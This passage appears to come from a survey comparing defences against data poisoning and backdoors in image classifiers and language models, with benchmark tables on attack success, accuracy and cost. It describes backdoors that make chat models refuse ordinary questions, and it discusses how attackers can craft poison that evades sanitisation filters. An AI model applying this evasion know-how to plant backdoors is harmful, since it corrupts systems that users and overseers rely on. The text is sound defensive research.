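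The tests of Δ-Influence showed that recall doesn't show whether the attack still works, so a comparison should also report the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy after retraining. It should also include the compute used, counting any training run needed before scoring can start, and the time people spend verifying examples.

The tests of GradSentry, the gradient-entropy filter, show how incomplete a measure the ASR can be. Zhao and colleagues compared it with GraCeFul, with CUBE, which clusters training examples by their internal descriptions, and with CleanGen, which leaves the data alone and changes how the model generates text. The table gives their results on the question-answering dataset CoQA, with 10% of the data poisoned and inserted words as triggers. The precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

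| Defence | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| CUBE | 0 | 70.9 | 100 | 20 | 964 s |
| GraCeFul | 0 | 74.9 | 100 | 100 | 306 s |
| GradSentry | 0 | 74.9 | 100 | 99 | 190 s |
| CleanGen | 0.2 | 54.0 | – | – | – |

All four defences do equally well on ASR, but two of them had large side effects. CUBE's precision of 20% at 10% poison means that it deleted half the dataset, and CleanGen lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. CUBE's deletions barely reduced accuracy, because the model learned the task nearly as well from half the examples. Accuracy might fall more with a smaller or more varied dataset.

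For language models, the measured ASR can understate how often the attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues count exact matches and describe the result as a lower bound. Suppose a backdoor makes a chat model refuse ordinary questions with one fixed sentence. If the cleaned model refuses them in different words, an exact-match test counts the attack as defeated, although the user still gets no answer. A better test would check whether the model answers the same question equally well with and without the trigger.

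Clean accuracy can mislead too, because it is an average over classes. In a test with 100 equally common classes, a class that loses 50 percentage points lowers the overall figure by only 0.5, and small gains elsewhere can cancel that. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured this for methods that repair a trained model. For each class $c$ they compute the loss

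$$D_c = \max\bigl(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

where $A_c$ is the clean accuracy on that class. They report the largest $D_c$ and the average over the worst fifth of the classes. To be fair to each method, they first picked its best version by the usual standards, which was the one with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%.

One repair of a CIFAR-100 model reduced the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points. Another repair lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52. In one test on traffic signs, I-BAU, which searches for the trigger by bilevel optimisation, raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 25. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the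 target class was not the class that lost the most accuracy in any repetition.

Part of these losses is probably noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 slightly random changes will always look bad. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy by two points, but its worst class still lost nine. Losses of 25 or 50 points, however, are too large for noise to explain. Song and colleagues did not study data cleaning, but a filter can do the same kind of damage if most of the examples it deletes come from one class.

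They also cite work in which repaired models with a low ASR quickly relearned the backdoor, or in which it lay dormant until someone reactivated it. If the poison is gone, retraining from scratch on the cleaned data avoids this problem, because the new model never had the backdoor.

Results from different papers are hard to combine. Abad and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found inconsistent set-ups, measures and assumptions about the attacker. In more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with how it was tested. A ranking from one paper may therefore not hold for another dataset or model.

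### SAGE and its 22 verified examples

*SAGE* is a good example because it reports most of these measures. Its method compares training images with a small set of verified images, some of which are poisons. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, this set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit at once. Han and colleagues therefore fit nothing to them. They first train a network $\phi$ on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. For each suspect image $x_i$ they then compute a weighted vote of the verified images:

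$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(\phi(x_i),\,\phi(x_j))}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(\phi(x_i),\,\phi(x_j))}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much more weight the closest images get in the vote. The method deletes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau = 13$, one of the values that training produced, and all 20 clean images have a similarity of 0.2 to the suspect image. The method then deletes the suspect image if the two poisons each have a similarity to it above $0.2 + \ln(10)/13$, or about 0.38.

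Training $\phi$ took half an hour on one graphics processor, and scoring 50,000 images took four minutes. The defender can reuse $\phi$ for other datasets and doesn't have to train a model on the poisoned data first.

Han and colleagues tested seven attacks, all using correctly labeled poisons. Three were targeted attacks with 500 poisons: feature collision, bullseye polytope (which surrounds the target image with poisons in feature space) and gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew. The table shows results for gradient matching at medium strength. ASR is the share of 20 trials in which the attack worked.

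| Defence | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Poisons found, of 500 | Images deleted, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94.9 | – | – |
| SAGE | 5 | 89.9 | 480 | 897 |
| EPIC | 5 | 87.9 | 60 | 20,174 |
| Deep k-NN | 10 | 90.1 | 39 | 225 |
| Confusion Training | 15 | 90.5 | – | – |
| Meta-Sift | 40 | 89.5 | 51 | 1,000 |

SAGE and EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients, both had an attack success rate of one in 20. But SAGE deleted under 2% of the data, while EPIC deleted 40%. EPIC also caught fewer poisons than the roughly 200 that deleting the same amount of data at random would have caught.

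Deep k-NN deleted 225 images, less than half a per cent of the dataset, and the model lost almost five points of accuracy. Deleting so few images shouldn't cause such a large loss. Some other difference between the defended and undefended training runs probably accounts for most of it, and may also account for part of the fall in ASR. A control that deleted a few hundred random images and trained in the same way would settle this, but the published comparison has none. The numbers of poisons found and images deleted don't depend on the final training run, so they are more reliable evidence for SAGE than accuracy or ASR.

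Across all three targeted attacks and three strengths, SAGE found 480 to 500 of the poisons and deleted 769 to 995 images, with a precision of 49% to 65%. The attack success rate was zero for feature collision and bullseye polytope. Feature collision is a weak test because it succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials without a defence.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and deleted only 61 clean images. The ASR fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successes in 20 to two, so chance could explain the difference.

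SAGE only partly protects against backdoors. The four attacks, Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, each put a trigger on 10% of the images in one class. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 (95.2) | 89.7 (94.7) | 93.8 (94.7) | 93.7 (94.5) |
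| SAGE | 13.1 (92.8) | 27.2 (94.9) | 46.2 (94.7) | 34.0 (94.0) |
| Activation clustering | 4.3 (90.2) | 89.2 (94.7) | 93.8 (94.5) | 93.8 (94.1) |
| SPECTRE | 12.4 (90.5) | 89.6 (94.3) | 56.1 (94.3) | 76.1 (94.0) |
| Confusion Training | 9.9 (91.5) | 80.7 (94.8) | 56.8 (94.1) | 76.1 (94.5) |
| FLARE | 4.5 (53.6) | 7.0 (55.1) | 10.2 (45.9) | 7.2 (49.4) |

FLARE, which looks for clusters in the activations of every layer, has the lowest ASR on the three Wicked attacks, but the model it leaves misclassifies about half of ordinary images. SAGE keeps accuracy above 92%, but its ASR is 27%, so the trigger still works on about one image in four. Activation clustering almost stops Narcissus but has no measurable effect on the other attacks, so a test with only one attack could have made it look either excellent or useless.

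SAGE's results depend heavily on the choice of clean examples. With a balanced verified set, it deleted about 180 to 220 clean images in one experiment (270 to 510 in the main tests). With clean examples drawn at random, it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 and needed about five verified poisons, instead of two, to find as much of the poison. This is probably because all the poisons in a targeted attack come from one class. If they are frogs, the vote on any frog image depends mostly on the verified frogs. When the verified set has no clean frogs, the nearest verified images to a clean frog are the two poisoned ones, so the method deletes it. A random sample of 20 images from ten classes misses a given class about 12% of the time.

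The figure of 22 understates the checking required, because somebody has to find the two poisons first. Only 1% of the images are poisoned, so a perfect inspector would look at about 200 to find two. The professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study caught under 14% of clean-label poisons. At that rate they would need to check more than 1,400 images, and they would wrongly flag over 100 clean ones. With 250 poisoned documents in ten million, even a perfect inspector would need to read about 80,000 to find two. SAGE is much more practical after an incident, when an investigation has already found a few poisons.

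The comparison is also uneven because none of the other defences received verified poisons. Meta-Sift, the only one of them that solves a bilevel problem, was designed to select a small clean set, but Han and colleagues used it to delete the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. It looks for examples that a model trained on clean data gets wrong. This suits poisons with false labels better than the correctly labelled poisons in these attacks, of which it found at most 21%. It also has no trusted set, so its weak result is not evidence about methods that differentiate the loss on a trusted set. Han and colleagues discuss DUTI and Meta-Weight-Net but didn't test them.

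### Gradients and features on language-model data

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare the gradient of a clean validation loss with feature-based detectors, such as spectral signatures, on the same poisoned data. The nearest comparisons start from a known bad output or known harmful examples. They can show how well gradients and internal representations identify related training examples, but they don't test the harder case where the trusted set lacks the trigger.

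Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest of these comparisons in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They fine-tuned three chat models on about 5,000 instructions, of which 250 were openly harmful or carried a trigger word and an altered answer. Each method then ranked the training examples, starting from a bad output. Their method, RepT, combines the model's internal representation of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to that representation at the first word of the answer, and compares examples by the cosine between these combined vectors. The table gives the percentage of each method's 100 top-ranked examples that were harmful or poisoned.

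| Score | Harmful, Llama-2-7B | Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful, Llama-3-8B | Backdoor, Llama-2-7B | Backdoor, Qwen2.5-7B | Backdoor, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Influence functions | 5.6 | 9.8 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| TracIn | 11.3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| LESS | 42.5 | 55.6 | 45.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| RepT | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

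LESS, which uses the cosine between gradients, is clearly the best of the parameter-gradient scores on harmful data. Short answers have larger gradients, so a plain dot product favours them whatever they contain. Against the backdoor, though, normalising the gradients hardly helped, and every parameter-gradient score performed close to random selection.

RepT's near-perfect results call for some caution. The researchers were testing their own method, having already argued that influence functions work badly on language models. The tests also used a fixed trigger word and answers altered in one consistent way, which suits any method that looks for similar examples. An independent benchmark, *DATE-LM* (2025), supports the milder conclusion that cosine similarity works better than dot products. In its tests on toxic and biased data, cosine scores consistently beat dot products and two approximations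 of influence functions, whether they compared gradients or internal descriptions. When the harm is obvious, normalisation may therefore matter more than the choice between gradients and internal descriptions.

Fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's refusals without any attacker. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe answers. They deleted the 20% that matched most closely and trained small models on the rest. They compared this with deleting 20% at random, deleting the 20% that a language model judged least safe, and using the harmful-minus-safe gradient score from He and colleagues.

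They then added an optimised string of text to harmful requests and counted how often each model complied. The rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. After filtering by the language-model judge, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%, hardly better than with no filtering. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for Qwen, equivalent to about 11 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary tasks mostly stayed close to that of the unfiltered models, although the filter had discarded about 188,000 examples.

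This is good evidence that a gradient can reveal effects that someone reading the text would miss. It doesn't test the method against poisoning, because nobody had planted anything in Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues describe SEAL, the bilevel selector, but don't include it in the comparison.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a case that most backdoor detectors weren't built for, in which fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. There is no trigger or fixed output, so methods like GraCeFul and GradSentry have no obvious pattern to find. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs by their gradients' similarity to the finished model's harmful answers. An insecure program outscored a secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% on Qwen. Guessing would give 50%, so the Qwen result is too weak for filtering.

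The cost of gradient scores depends heavily on how one computes them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), ranking 378,341 preference pairs for a seven-billion-parameter model with LESS took 128 hours on an H100 processor, or $320 at $2.50 an hour. A probe, which scores examples by a direction in the model's internal activations, took 12 hours and cost $30, while a language-model judge cost $500. Reddy and colleagues scored more than twice as many examples in about eight processor-hours, or around $20 at the same rate. They used a scoring model with only 0.6 billion parameters and computed gradients in only its last four blocks. At these prices, retraining and human checking will often cost more than the scores.

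### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence or were designed without it in mind, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison to damage the model while looking normal to anomaly detectors, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data. With 3% poison, the error rate of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks, which took no account of the defences, were ineffective against the same detectors.

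The weakness is the assumption that poison looks unusual. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, makes the same criticism of filters that detect outliers in a model's features. An attacker can place poisons close together or optimise them to resemble clean data.

A validation gradient measures whether an example does harm, so a poisoned example can't escape detection just by looking normal. The method should therefore work better against an attack that raises the overall error rate, since the damage would appear in the trusted loss. Koh and colleagues' results do not test this. Keeping the trusted set secret would make it harder for an attacker to tune poison against it. Secrecy helps much less against a backdoor, because the attacker only has to guess that the trusted set lacks the trigger, and that guess is nearly always right.

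Han and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade SAGE but tested none of these methods. The attacker could try to make poisons look less like the verified poisons or more like the verified clean images. That is difficult without the feature network and without knowing which images the defender will verify, since the defender chooses them after the attack. The attacker could also make the poisons more varied, which requires neither. This would weaken the assumption that two verified poisons represent the rest, though each poison might then contribute less to the attack.

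### The families side by side

The table counts training runs on the full dataset, including the final run on the cleaned data. The entries for attacks describe the best evidence so far, mostly from tests against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

| Family | Trusted data needed | Training runs | Attacks covered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gradient, single score | Tens to thousands of clean examples | 1–2 | Wrong labels; general damage; harmful answers without a trigger | Weak signal when the trusted set lacks the trigger |
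| Validation gradient, full bilevel optimisation | Tens to thousands of clean examples | 2 to many | Same as for a single score | Same weak signal, and overfitting to the trusted set |
| Tracing a bad output | At least one bad output | 2; thousands for the subset method | Backdoors and targeted attacks | Someone must notice the attack first |
| Similarity to known harmful answers | Ten to tens of thousands of harmful examples | 1–2 | Data that weaken refusals without a trigger | Misses kinds of harm that the examples lack |
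| Clusters and directions in features | None | 2 | Backdoors with wrong labels | Poisoned and clean examples may not separate |
| Labels of neighbours | None | 1–2 | Feature collision and related attacks | Poisons can outvote clean neighbours |
| Learning behaviour | None, or a small clean set | 1–2 | Backdoors that the model learns fast; isolated targeted poisons | Can delete or unlearn much clean data |
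| Two-way split (Meta-Sift) | None | Five short runs and a final one | Poison with false labels | Finds few clean-label poisons; fails at about half poison |
| Similarity to verified examples (SAGE) | About 20 clean examples and 2 poisons | 1, and a reusable feature network | Clean-label targeted attacks; backdoors in part | Needs poisons that resemble the rest |
| Gradient patterns in text data | None | 1 | Triggers with a fixed added output | Untested on attacks that replace the answer |
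| Rewriting the examples | Benign examples, for best results | 1 | Backdoors and harmful text, in part | The attack often survives |
| Repairing the model | About 1,000 clean examples, or 5% of the data | None after the poisoned model | Small triggers that work on many inputs | Large losses in single classes; the backdoor may return |
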